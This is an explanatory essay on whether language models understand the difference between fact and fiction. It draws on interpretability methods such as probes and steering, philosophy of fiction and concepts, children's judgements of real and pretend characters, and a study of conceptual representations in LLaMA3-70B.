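# Do language models understand the difference between fact and fiction?

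## Truth, fiction and what a language model has to keep apart

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. The training text includes news reports, textbooks, forum posts, honest mistakes, lies, novels and fan fiction, and in the basic form of training nobody labels which is which. People use the same model to look things up and to write stories, so it can fail either by giving first aid advice from a fantasy novel or by interrupting a fairy tale to say that dragons do not exist.

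Whether language models understand the difference between fact and fiction is partly an empirical question about how they behave and what happens inside them. It is also a philosophical question, because "fiction" is harder to define than it seems. An experimenter who treats fiction as a kind of falsehood will build a test that cannot detect whether a model understands the difference.

### How a language model learns

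A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next, which Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, write as P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", the token "be" should have the highest probability. The model is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on numerical weights. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the token that followed and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over text that often runs to trillions of words. To generate text, the program picks a probable next token, appends it and runs the model again.

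If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, its error is −log p. Suppose the training text includes *The Lord of the Rings*, J. R. R. Tolkien's novel about a hobbit named Frodo who sets out to destroy a magic ring. A model that gives "Mordor" a probability of 0.5 after "Frodo carried the One Ring to" has an error of about 0.69, the same as if it gave "France" a probability of 0.5 after "Paris is the capital of". The error depends only on how well the model predicted the text, so it doesn't measure whether the text is true.

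A model trained to predict text may learn translation or arithmetic because they help with prediction, and it might learn to distinguish fact from fiction for the same reason. To infer from the training objective alone that a model can't understand truth is to commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. The fallacy is to mistake the objective that shaped a system for a complete description of what the system does. One has to examine the trained model to find out whether it distinguishes fact from fiction.

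A language model passes its input through many layers of calculation before it makes a prediction. Each token enters as a list of numbers, and each layer updates these lists using information from other tokens. This lets the model link "it" to "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy". The list of numbers computed for a piece of text at a given layer is called an activation. In a large model, an activation can contain thousands of numbers, with no labels to show what they represent.

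A language model trained only to predict text is called a base model. It continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Given a question, it may add more questions, as if continuing an exam paper. It has no default role and can continue a news report or a ghost story equally well. Developers then train it on example prompts with suitable responses, and after that on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless ones. The resulting post-trained model answers by default as an assistant whose statements users take at face value. Because of this difference, a finding about one kind of model may not hold for the other.

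### Probes, AUROC and steering

A model's answers alone are weak evidence that it distinguishes fact from fiction. Many people have written "Frodo is a fictional character", and a model could repeat that sentence without drawing any general distinction. Researchers therefore also look at the model's activations, and a few tools are common in that work.

A linear probe is a simple classifier, separate from the model, that predicts a property from the model's activations using a weighted sum. For a simplified activation of three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and probe weights of (1, 0.5, −2), the sum is 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. Because the sum is above zero, the probe classifies the statement as true. Researchers find the weights by running many statements with known labels through the model and fitting the weights that best separate the activations of true statements from those of false ones. They then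 test the probe on statements not used in the fitting. If it classifies these well, its weights define a truth direction, a direction in the space of activations along which true and false statements separate.

Such a probe is usually scored by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Say a probe gives three true statements the scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three false ones 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The true statement has the higher score in eight of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the cases backwards, which is a sign that it has picked up some difference between them. Because only the ranking counts, a probe can reach an AUROC of 1 and still label every statement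 true if its cut-off is too low.

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner therefore call an activation a representation only if it carries the information and the information helps guide what the model does. They add that a representation must also be capable of being wrong, which requires a theory of what it is supposed to track. In their example, a model wrongly follows a singular subject with a plural verb, and a probe detects "plural" in its activation. A researcher can then shift the activation towards "singular" and see whether the verb changes.

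Steering is one such intervention. The researcher adds a direction to the model's activations, at a chosen strength, and checks whether the model's behaviour changes. For example, a researcher might add a truth direction while the model processes "Rome is the capital of France" and see whether the model becomes more likely to call the statement correct. If nothing changes, the probe may have found a by-product. If the answer flips, the direction influences behaviour, but it could still represent something other than truth, such as how readily people agree with a sentence.

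### Four statements and a made-up name

The choice of statements affects what a probe can reveal. The small set below is enough to show where the problem is.

| Statement | As a claim about the world | According to Tolkien's novel | Has a model probably met the subject? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | True | Not at issue | Yes |
| Rome is the capital of France | False | Not at issue | Yes |
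| Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor | Not true | True | Yes |
| Gandalf carried the One Ring to Mordor | Not true | False | Yes |
| Orrin Veltask carried the Grey Lamp to Dusmere | Nothing to go on | Not at issue | No |

A classifier with only the labels "true" and "false" has to give the Frodo sentence one of them. If it labels the sentence false, like the one about Rome, it is right about the world but doesn't distinguish Frodo from Gandalf, a wizard in the same novel who never takes the Ring anywhere near Mordor. If it labels the sentence true, like the one about Paris, it may be responding to what a widely read text supports, whatever kind of text that is. Neither result would be a plain success or failure. We want to know whether the model can register both that the sentence is false about the world and that it is true in the novel.

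Falsehood also doesn't make a work fiction. Kroon and Voltolini (2011), in *Fiction*, their entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, point out that if it did, a physics textbook with mistakes in it would count. And a novelist who invents scenes about real people might, by luck, describe exactly what happened, in which case the book would be entirely true but still a novel.

García-Carpintero's *Truth in Fiction Reprised* distinguishes three uses of sentences about fictional characters, with Jane Austen's *Emma* as the example. When Austen writes that Emma Woodhouse had lived nearly twenty-one years in the world, it would be silly to correct her. A reader who reports that Emma is nearly twenty-one in the novel says something true, and "fifty-one" would be a mistake. Someone who says that Emma is a fictional character is also right, but is talking about the actual world. "Frodo is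 a fictional character" is likewise true of the actual world, as facts about Paris are, so a rule that labels every sentence about Frodo false gets it wrong.

Orrin Veltask is an invented name that a model has presumably never seen. Still, nothing in the sentence rules out that Dusmere is a real hamlet and Veltask a man who lived there. Being unknown is different from being fictional, because it depends on the reader: Frodo is as unknown as Veltask to somebody who has never heard of Tolkien. This creates a practical problem with language models. Frodo appears in far more text than most real people do, so familiarity, meaning how likely a model is to have seen something in training, is not a reliable sign that the thing is real. A probe that separates Paris from Dusmere may have detected only familiarity. Known fiction, meaning published stories that the model has probably encountered, provides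 a check because it is familiar but unreal.

### Three accounts of fiction

Searle (1975), in *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, explains fiction by the commitments a writer makes rather than by falsehood. He compares a *New York Times* report from December 1972 with the opening of Iris Murdoch's novel *The Red and the Green*, in which a second lieutenant potters about a Dublin garden in April 1916. Nearly every word in both passages is literal. But the reporter is making assertions, so she must answer for their truth, be able to produce evidence for them, and believe them. Murdoch makes none of these commitments, so she has made no mistake if no such lieutenant ever lived. On Searle's view, she is pretending to assert, with no intent to deceive, under shared conventions that suspend the usual commitments but leave the meanings of the words unchanged. A liar breaks the rules of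 assertion without needing any such conventions.

Searle infers that no property of the text itself, in syntax or in meaning, identifies it as fiction. His claim concerns what makes a text fiction, so a text can still contain good clues for a system that learns only from text. Kroon and Voltolini discuss one candidate, free indirect discourse, in which a narrator gives a character's thoughts in the third person. Some theorists thought it occurred only in novels until others found it in Hemingway's early journalism, so it suggests fiction but doesn't guarantee it. A model could sort most texts correctly from clues like this, but a writer could mislead it by faking them. The reporter Janet Cooke misled human readers in a similar way in 1980 with "Jimmy's World", a largely invented story in the *Washington Post* that won a Pulitzer Prize she later returned.

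An author's commitments can also change within a single book. Conan Doyle invented Holmes but set the stories in the real London, so Searle counts it as the author's mistake if Holmes and Watson travel from Baker Street to Paddington by a geographically impossible route. Searle also reads the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*, on happy and unhappy families, as a genuine assertion by Tolstoy. On this account, a competent reader keeps track of who vouches for what, and what would count as a mistake, in each passage, because a single label for the whole book is too coarse.

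The philosopher David Lewis asked what makes a sentence true in a story when the author never wrote it. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, answers using possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been. Badura and Berto (2018), in *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision*, lay out his proposals. On the simplest one, "in story f, A" is true if and only if A is true in every world where someone tells f as known fact. This makes too few sentences true in the story. Emily Brontë does not describe Heathcliff's clothes at his last meeting with Catherine in *Wuthering Heights*, so he comes dressed as a circus clown in some of the worlds that fit her text, and the proposal can't make it true in the story that he doesn't.

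Lewis's next version uses similarity to the actual world. "In story f, A" is true if some world where f is told as fact and A holds is closer to ours than any world where f is told as fact and A fails. It is now true in the story that Heathcliff dresses like a country gentleman and that gravity works on the moors. The chapter *Fictional truth* defends a close relative of this idea, the Reality Principle, under which anything that would have been the case if the story's basic claims had held is true in the story. The problem is that this approach brings too many facts about the actual world into stories. Badura and Berto observe that it makes it true in the Sherlock Holmes stories that Donald Trump wins the 2016 election.

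So Lewis offers another version that measures closeness from the beliefs openly shared where the story originated. The Sun may then circle the Earth in a medieval tale, even if the tale never mentions it. Badura and Berto object with the example of an imagined novel written in Nazi Germany by an opponent of the Nazis. The analysis would make the prejudices of the surrounding society true in the novel, even though the novel rejects them. Every version has counterexamples, but they all start from a large stock of beliefs about the world and withdraw the ones the story overrides. A reader therefore needs to know a lot about the real world to understand novels well.

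Truth in a story also has gaps. Tolkien's text does not settle whether Frodo has an odd or even number of hairs on his feet. By Lewis's analyses, it is true in the novel that the number is odd or even, but neither answer is true there. *Unreal Patterns* (Beverley, Logan and Smith, 2025) makes the same point with the eye colour of Superman's grandmother's grandfather, since a real man's eyes would have had some colour even if nobody knew it. "Not true in the story" is therefore a wider category than "false in the story", and an experiment needs statements that the text excludes, like the one about Gandalf. Stories can also contradict themselves. Watson's single war wound is in his shoulder in one story and in his leg in another. In *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"*, Lewis (1983) prefers to say that each location is true in the stories but the two together are not, so "A" and "B" can each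 be true in a fiction when "A and B" is not.

Kendall Walton's account of fiction begins with children's games, such as one in which two boys in a garden decide that tree stumps are bears. As Semeijn (2023) summarises the theory, a proposition is true in the game if and only if the game requires its players to imagine it. The stumps are props, and Walton (2013), in *Prop Oriented Make-Believe, Metaphor, Fictionalism*, calls the rule that stumps count as bears a principle of generation. A stump hidden under leaves is a bear in the game before either boy finds it, so what is true in the game does not depend on what the players think. A novel is a more elaborate prop, and its reader can be wrong about Frodo just as the boys can be wrong about how many bears there are.

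On this account, a competent reader has to know whether to imagine or believe what a text says, as well as what it says. A reader can do both at once. Kroon and Voltolini report that Walton counts Norman Mailer's *The Executioner's Song*, a novelistic account of a real execution, as fiction because it directs its readers to imagine the events. Many critics regard this as a flaw, since an exciting history is still a history, and they have a point if the aim is to sort books. But Walton's looser category may be better for describing what readers do with a text. Lewis himself came to accept much of Walton's view, and by 1983 he was describing fiction as a cooperative game in which storytellers pretend to pass on history and audiences pretend to learn it.

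Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of fiction, and some doubt that one exists. The question about language models can be studied without one, because the philosophical work separates two tasks that a reader has to manage. The first is telling whether a text is fiction, and Searle and Walton disagree about what makes it so. The second is working out what is true in the story, which is Lewis's main question.

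### Four abilities

The phrase "knowing fact from fiction" covers several abilities that can come apart, in people as well as in machines.

One is sorting, which means putting texts or statements under the right heading. A bookseller can sort novels by their covers without reading a page, and a model might likewise rely on surface features. A linear probe bears most directly on this ability, so a high AUROC alone is little evidence of anything deeper.

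Tracking what is true inside a story is a different skill from sorting fact from fiction. Someone who believes that Sherlock Holmes was a historical detective could answer every quiz question about him correctly and fail only when asked whether he was real. Tracking becomes hard when one story contains another. Lewis discusses a song in which the singer plays a stockman called Ugly Dave, who boasts of ever greater feats. In the song it is true that Dave is lying, and a listener who thinks that Dave really is the best at everything has misunderstood it. Lewis admits that he cannot say how pretending to pretend differs from simply pretending, although listeners easily tell the two apart.

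A model also needs to let the distinction govern its inferences and actions. In *The Lord of the Rings*, the leaves of a plant called athelas help to heal the wounded. A model might label the novel as fiction, answer questions about athelas perfectly, and still suggest the plant to a user with an infected cut. Psychologists of pretence describe this kind of error using two mental models, one of reality and one of the imagined scene. Kroon and Voltolini explain that beliefs used within the imagined scene should not lead to the actions they would normally produce. A complete barrier between the two would also be wrong, because people learn real things from novels, such as London geography. Lewis warns that an author may be mistaken or may deceive readers who trust the background, and that someone who already has enough misleading evidence may believe a falsehood as soon as a story states it.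 The model therefore has to be selective about what it carries from fiction to reality and from reality to fiction. Behavioural tests and steering are both relevant to this ability because they show whether a distinction inside the model affects what it does.

Having the concept of fiction seems to require more than keeping fact and fiction apart. A sleepwalker who steers around the furniture while acting out a dream is using a picture of the room and a picture of the dream world, and keeps them separate well enough not to fall over. Yet Kroon and Voltolini cite the view that sleepwalkers are not engaged in make-believe. They seem to lack the awareness that one of the pictures is only pretence. Some psychologists and philosophers conclude that to pretend, one must represent one's own representations and recognise that what is true in the imagined scene does not justify conclusions about the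 world. The psychologist Josef Perner objects that this requirement is too strong, because young children do not yet have the notion of a representation. If he is right, a child can pretend to be a bear without a theory of what pretending is, and a machine that handles stories correctly in every practical respect might not need such a theory either. How far the argument applies to machines depends on what it takes to have a concept.

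## What a concept is and how a culture teaches one

Someone who sees a large white bird and thinks "that's a swan" is using a concept, and so is someone who opens a paperback and thinks "that's a novel". Concepts let us apply what we already know to a new case. We can expect that the bird may fly off, and that the events in the book probably never happened. Philosophers often write a concept's name in capitals, so SWAN refers to the concept rather than the birds. They disagree widely about what a concept is. Stokhof (2025), in *On Travelling Concepts*, lists mental representations, Platonic entities, patterns of behaviour and linguistic expressions among the things that concepts might be. A program that sorted novels from histories without a mistake would have the concept FICTION on some of these views and lack it on others.

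An old view holds that a concept is a definition, a set of conditions that all its members and nothing else meet. This works well for TRIANGLE but not for most everyday concepts, including FICTION. Readers still recognise a novel when they see one, and pattern accounts try to explain how.

### Concepts as learned patterns

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks what all games have in common. Chess has a winner, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it doesn't win anything. Tennis takes skill, while ring-a-ring-a-roses takes hardly any. Card games share some features with board games and others with ball games, but there seems to be no feature that all games share. Wittgenstein calls this overlap family resemblance, because build, eye colour and gait overlap among relatives in the same way. People teach the word "game" by giving examples and expecting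 the learner to carry on in the same way.

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch tested this idea in experiments in the 1970s. People rate a robin as a better example of a bird than a penguin, and they are quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird. Rosch explained this with prototypes, which are sets of features that members of a category typically have. If the features for BIRD are feathers, a beak, flight, song and a nest in a tree, a robin has all five, a penguin has two and a trout has none. Prototypes don't explain everything, though. The psychologist Frank Keil found that children who hear about a skunk altered to look and behave like a cat still say it is a skunk, so they must be using some idea of what makes an animal the kind it is.

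The philosopher Paul Churchland described the pattern view geometrically. An activation of three numbers is a point in a three-dimensional space. An activation of thousands of numbers is a point in a space that nobody can picture, but that space still has distances and regions. In one of his examples, a small neural network learned to tell the sonar echoes of undersea mines from those of rocks. Training adjusted the network until mine echoes produced activations in one region and rock echoes in another, with the clearest cases near the middle of each. For Churchland, having a concept means having such a region, with the prototype at its centre. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that no two brains or networks have the same neurons, so their spaces have different dimensions and nobody could share a concept with anyone else. Churchland answered that we should compare the distances between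 points. Two systems have similar concepts if, say, SWAN is close to GOOSE and far from TEAPOT in both.

*Second Thoughts on Paradigms*, by the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, describes how a learner might acquire such regions. Johnny, a small boy who already recognises birds, is walking through a zoo with his father. His father points to a swan and names it. Johnny then calls another bird a swan, and his father says that it's a goose. Johnny gets the next swan right but calls a duck a goose, and his father corrects him again. By the end of the afternoon he can identify all three as well as his father can. Kuhn suggests that the walk has changed what Johnny sees. He now notices the length and curve of a neck more and other features less, and birds that used to look equally alike fall into separate clusters. Johnny still can't say what a swan is, but when he sees one he can infer that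 there must be water nearby.

Kuhn concludes that Johnny is better off judging a new bird by its similarity to the birds he knows than by boundaries a philosopher might draw around the clusters. If the boundaries run close to the birds Johnny has already met, the next swan may fall outside them even though it is obviously a swan. If they run so far out that they almost meet, Johnny loses the knowledge that no bird is halfway between a swan and a goose. Boundaries between these two extremes work for a while, but any new bird may force the philosopher to redraw them.

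### What the community supplies

Kuhn was also building a computer model of this kind of learning. The machine receives each stimulus as a string of numbers and transforms it, and the distance between two results represents how alike the stimuli are. The machine can find suitable transformations itself if the stimuli are capable of forming clusters and someone tells it which ones belong together. Johnny needs the same help, because his father taught him that there were swans, geese and ducks, and he did not discover this himself.

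His father didn't invent the categories either. He passed on a way of sorting birds that his community had found useful, which makes the classification cultural. The corrections matter as much as the examples because anything resembles anything else in some respect. A child shown only one swan can't tell whether the word covers swans, white things or anything that floats. The father can also be wrong, and a zookeeper may correct him.

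According to Kuhn, scientists learn much of their trade in this way. Physics students often report that they understood a chapter perfectly but can't solve the problems at the end. The difficulty usually disappears once they see how a new problem resembles one they have already solved. Students entering a specialty work through nearly the same exercises, such as the inclined plane and the conical pendulum, and they come to agree on how to treat problems that none of them has seen before.

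People who have always agreed on how to apply a concept can still disagree about a new case. Kuhn gives the example of two physicists. One takes resistance to be voltage divided by current, and the other takes it to be whatever a Wheatstone bridge, a measuring instrument, registers. They agree about every past experiment. Then someone applies a higher voltage than ever before, and the ratio of voltage to current changes. The first physicist has to say that the resistance has changed, but the second can say that Ohm's law has failed. Kuhn uses the case to warn philosophers against reading rules into a community's practice, since different rules can fit everything the community has done so far.

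A community provides the examples and corrections that teach a concept, but the world and the human mind limit which classifications it can pass on. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, treat culture as a shared field of meaning and follow a tradition of representing concepts as points or regions in a geometric space. They describe experiments in which large groups of people invented categories from scratch. The resulting systems were surprisingly similar, although individuals differed considerably in their preferences and associations. Weak biases that many people share seem to add up when the group is large.

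### Recombining concepts

Gareth Evans argued in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that someone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is rich must also be able to think that Anna is rich and that Ben is tall. Philosophers call this the generality constraint, and the ability to sort things isn't enough to meet it. The sonar network fails because it can respond to a mine but can't think that fishermen fear mines. A system that could only classify fiction would fail too, because it could label *Emma* a novel but couldn't think that somebody once mistook *Emma* for a biography.

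Fodor made a related objection to prototypes. A typical pet is a dog or a cat, a typical fish is something like a trout, and a typical pet fish is a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. The prototype for PET FISH therefore doesn't come from combining the prototypes for PET and FISH, although anyone who understands the two words understands the phrase. SCIENCE FICTION has the same problem. Typical science might be a laboratory experiment and typical fiction a novel about an unhappy family, but combining them wouldn't produce a typical science fiction story, such as one about a spaceship.

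A reader can understand "Estonian science fiction about beekeeping" without having come across any, so a pattern theorist can't fully explain this by saying that people learn SCIENCE FICTION from its own examples. The theorist's better reply seems to be that Evans's condition applies to a whole thinker. A system that has learned many patterns might be able to combine them, even though no single pattern can.

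Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks either fail to recombine ideas as systematically as people do or succeed only by implementing the symbols and rules of a conventional computer program. Millière and Buckner review tests in which researchers withhold certain combinations during training and then present them. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, put known words into new positions almost perfectly. They did very badly at first when the test required new sentence structures, though later work traced much of this failure to quirks in the tests. Researchers have also found that some language models link a thing to its attributes by adding the same tag to the activations for both, which is one way for learned patterns to combine. Whether such a mechanism amounts to symbols and rules is still disputed, but it weakens the claim that learned patterns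 can't be combined.

### Concepts and reasons

A parrot might learn to squawk "red" whenever someone shows it a red thing. Robert Brandom, building on Wilfrid Sellars, denies that this parrot would have the concept RED, however reliable it became. The parrot doesn't know that red things are coloured, that nothing is red and green all over, or that poor light is a reason to look again. For Sellars and Brandom, a concept is a position in a network of inferences, so having one concept requires having others.

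For Brandom, using a concept is also social. A person who calls something red commits herself to that claim, and others may ask her for reasons, much as Searle's reporter has to answer for the truth of her report. Speakers keep track of what each is committed to and entitled to say. By this standard, a system that labels *The Lord of the Rings* as fiction but still recommends athelas for an infected cut lacks the concept of fiction.

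The pattern theorist has a partial answer, because Johnny does draw conclusions from his sorting. If aggression is one of the qualities that separate his clusters, he has learned to keep away from geese. Churchland's regions can have similar effects, since each layer's activation feeds the next layer and eventually affects the system's behaviour. But the conclusion a system usually draws may not be the one it ought to draw. A man who expects bad luck every time he sees a black cat is consistent but wrong. The pattern theorist can appeal to the community again, because people correct inferences as well as labels. If a child leaves out porridge for a storybook bear, someone soon tells her that no bear is coming. Brandom would want more, since a full participant also gives reasons and corrects other people.

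Conceptual role semantics, a related theory, holds that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. It has attracted researchers who study language models because text contains so much evidence about which ideas go together. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent in the world, so their meaning would come from such relations. The theory faces serious objections. If every relation contributes to meaning, learning one fact about swans could change all of a person's concepts. It is also unclear how relations among symbols could determine what would make a sentence true. Ned Block, who developed a version of the theory, also required the network of concepts to connect sensory input with behaviour, and a language model has neither in any straightforward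 sense.

### What a concept refers to

Fodor thought that accounts based on sorting or inference got the explanation backwards. On his view, DOG is a mental symbol that refers to dogs, and having it means being able to think about dogs. People who have the concept can often pick dogs out too, but having the concept is not the same as having that ability. Many people can wonder whether the tree outside is an elm without being able to tell an elm from a beech. Sorting also fails to distinguish some concepts. A machine that picks out three-sided figures and one that picks out figures with three angles will make identical piles, but thinking about sides is different from thinking about angles.

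If a system only sorts things, it is also hard to say when it has made a mistake. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog in which flies, and occasionally bees, cause a certain neural state. If the state stands for whatever causes it, it stands for "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. Similarly, a classifier that responds to novels and occasionally to vivid journalism could be an imperfect detector of fiction or a perfect detector of dramatic scenes, and we couldn't tell which from its sorting record alone.

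Many philosophers reply that a state stands for what evolution or learning selected it to respond to. When Johnny calls a goose a swan, he is wrong because his father's corrections are training him to respond to swans. Others say that what a state stands for depends on the wider community. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word refers to a thing through a chain of use that goes back to when someone first applied the word to it, so a speaker can refer to the thing while knowing little about it. A man who thinks he has arthritis in his thigh is still thinking about arthritis, so his doctor can correct him by explaining that it affects only joints. Some philosophers extend this to language models, because the people who wrote the training text were already linked to the things they wrote about. Critics answer that a speaker inherits a word's reference only by intending to use the word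 as others do, and that a model may have no intentions.

Putnam held that members of a kind share an essence, so a liquid counts as water because it is H₂O. In *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Kuukkanen (2010) defends a reply closer to the pattern view. He argues that such a property may be necessary but isn't sufficient, and sets out the alternative that relations of similarity and difference determine what a term covers.

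The alternative looks attractive for FICTION because novels have no hidden chemistry for the word to refer to. In *Science Fiction as a Genre*, Terrone contrasts water, which is H₂O whatever people associate with it, with categories that communities create for their own purposes. The nature of such a category can depend on what people use it for.

### Fiction and science as taught categories

The philosopher Stacie Friend argues in *Fiction as a Genre* (2012) that fiction and non-fiction are broad genres, and that a work belongs to one or the other because of a cluster of features, none of them essential. Features that are standard for fiction, such as invented characters, tend to place a work in that genre, while contra-standard features tend to exclude it. Vladimir Nabokov's *Pale Fire* is a novel even though its structure, a 999-line poem with notes by an invented and unreliable commentator,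 is contra-standard for fiction.

So far, FICTION looks like Wittgenstein's GAME, but Friend, like Searle, holds that the text alone can't settle whether a work is fiction. The Roman historian Tacitus made up speeches and described a general's dream, but he was still writing non-fiction, because he intended to write history and his readers knew the conventions. Historians began to abandon invented speeches only in the late sixteenth century, apparently under the influence of a legal idea of fact that required evidence. Friend suggests that if Tacitus's books had been written in the mid-twentieth century, they might have counted as fiction. A classifier that saw only the words would have to give both versions the same label.

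The label also changes which criticisms are fair. James Frey published *A Million Little Pieces* as a memoir, and readers were outraged to learn that he had fabricated it. They would not have minded if he had called it a novel. In Brandom's terms, calling a book non-fiction commits its author to more than calling it fiction does. Abell (2015), in *Genre, Interpretation and Evaluation*, argues that genres are distinguished by the purposes their works are meant to serve, not by their features. If she is right, a learner has to work out what people are trying to do with a text, and the text's features are only evidence of that.

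SCIENCE also seems to be a cluster of this kind. Physicists rely heavily on equations such as f = ma, but Kuhn observes that taxonomy may have few such laws or none. Members of a scientific community share training, a literature and a set of standard examples, which for botanists includes collections of dried plants. A person who recognises science by its white coats and equations has learned a prototype that a fraud can imitate. Using the concept well also requires knowing that a failed prediction counts against a theory but not against a space opera.

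These categories can change over time without becoming different categories. Terrone cites an 1898 reviewer who described what we now call science fiction as romances that put the latest results of science into imaginative form, and who counted a novel about a Stone Age boy among them. Readers today would probably call that book historical fiction. They expect science fiction to contain something new, such as an android, and to offer some rational account of how it could exist. Terrone considers science fiction the same genre throughout because the community's expectations changed gradually, each growing out of the last.

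Terrone also distinguishes invented individuals from invented kinds. Emma Bovary never existed, but she belongs to a real kind, human beings. Roy Batty, an android in the film *Blade Runner*, is invented, and so is his kind. A reader who knows what kinds of things exist can tell from that alone that Batty is fictional, but not that Emma Bovary is.

### How children sort real people from pretend ones

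In *Judgments About Fact and Fiction by Children From Religious and Nonreligious Backgrounds*, Corriveau, Chen and Harris (2015) examined how upbringing affects children's judgements of who is real. Their first experiment involved 66 children aged about five and six from in and around Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some went to church, some attended a parochial (religious) school, some did both, and 16 did neither.

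Each child had a box marked "real", with a picture of a teacher who was teaching, and a box marked "pretend", with a picture of a flamingo that was painting. The children first sorted pictures of people they said they had heard of, such as George Washington or Snow White. Then the experimenter told them nine short stories about new people. After each story, the child put the character's picture in a box and explained why.

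The stories came from the Bible, and each had three versions. In the religious version of one story, God sends Joseph dreams that warn of storms, and Joseph uses them to help a king. In the fantastical version he sees the future by magic, and in the realistic version he is good at looking at clouds. Every child heard three stories of each type, and the researchers varied which characters appeared in which version. The table shows the proportion of characters each group put in the "real" box.

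| Group | Realistic stories | Religious stories | Fantastical stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| No church, public school (16 children) | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Church, public school (16) | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| No church, parochial school (18) | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Church, parochial school (16) | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

All four groups sorted the familiar figures well, averaging at least 1.75 out of 2. They also agreed about realistic stories but disagreed sharply about religious ones. Secular children mentioned religion 24 times when explaining their choices, each time to justify calling a character pretend. When religious children mentioned religion after a religious story, they had judged the character real in 81 per cent of cases.

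The researchers had not expected religious children to be more willing to accept the fantastical characters, so they ran a second experiment with 16 secular and 17 Catholic children. It used eight fantastical stories whose characters had everyday names. In one, John waves a stick and parts either a sea, as in the Bible, or a mountain. Half the stories contained the word "magic". Secular children judged 16 per cent of the characters real and Catholic children 50 per cent, the rate expected from guessing. Whether the event came from the Bible made no significant difference, so half-remembered Bible stories don't explain the gap. The word "magic" made both groups less likely to answer "real", so the Catholic children weren't mistaking magic for miracles. Corriveau and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that religious children have a broader idea of what can happen.

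The groups were small, and churchgoing families may differ from other families in ways besides religion. An earlier study by Vaden and Woolley also found that religious background had no effect on stories that left God out. Still, the difference on religious stories was large, and it appeared whether children encountered religion at church or only at school.

Both groups of children seem to reason alike, treating a person in an impossible story as pretend, but they differ over what is impossible. On Fodor's view, they share one concept of fiction and hold different beliefs about the world. Their agreement about familiar figures supports that reading over the alternative, that their communities taught them different concepts. Even so, the beliefs their communities taught had a large effect on how the children sorted new cases.

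The children's method also fails on realistic fiction. A child who asks only whether the events could happen will take Tom Sawyer for a historical person, as Corriveau and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers made up their realistic stories too, by removing the miracles, yet they scored "real" as the correct answer. Children also make the opposite mistake. *Revisiting the fantasy reality distinction* (2016) describes how researchers mostly studied children who believe in beings like Santa Claus and largely overlooked children who judge real things unreal. Young children often say that merely unlikely events, such as finding an alligator under the bed, are impossible. A good test of the concept therefore needs to include realistic fiction and true events that are hard to believe.

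### Concepts learned from text alone

Unlike Johnny, whose father could point at birds, a base language model learns by predicting text. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) investigates how much conceptual structure a model can acquire this way. It gives base models, chiefly LLaMA3-70B, a reverse dictionary task. The prompt contains some descriptions, each followed by the matching word, and ends with a new description, such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky". The model should answer "moon". LLaMA3-70B produced the exact word 79.5 per cent of the time with one example and 89.5 per cent of the time with 24.

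The researchers also planted a false example that paired the test description with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it gave the right word more often. A lookup table that matched descriptions to labels would have kept copying the meaningless label.

They then compared the distances between concepts in the model's activations, as Churchland had proposed. The arrangement after one example correlated at 0.80 with the arrangement after 120 examples, and after 24 examples the correlation was 0.97, so the arrangement depended little on the particular prompt. Other models whose arrangements were closer to LLaMA3-70B's tended to score higher on tests of language understanding and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83.

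The distances matched many human judgements. On a standard set of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, the model's distances correlated at 0.78 with the ratings, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. A prototype method applied to the activations assigned objects to categories such as animals and food with 90.6 per cent accuracy. Xu and colleagues also predicted how people rate things on particular scales, such as animals by speed, and found correlations above 0.5 for 48 of 52 combinations of category and scale. The activations also helped to predict brain activity in people looking at pictures of the objects.

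The match was weaker when people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. The model made the same choice 52.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and because people's own choices vary, the highest achievable score is about 68 per cent. The model matched people's choices least often when they were based on colour or texture, which suggests that text conveys these properties poorly. Xu and colleagues also warn that models don't necessarily use these representations when they generate ordinary text.

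Most of the comparisons with people involved concrete objects, so they are limited evidence about the concept FICTION. The reverse dictionary also worked for more abstract words, but finding the word that fits a description is easier than deciding whether a memoir of doubtful accuracy counts as fiction.

### Five tests

The accounts disagree about which abilities are essential to having a concept, but between them they suggest five tests for FICTION.

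- Sorting new cases: can the system classify works it has never met, including believable novels and strange but true reports?
- Recombination: can it use the concept in new thoughts, such as the thought that a historian mistook a novel for a diary?
- Inference: does classifying something as fiction change what the system concludes and does, for instance whether it relies on a medical claim?
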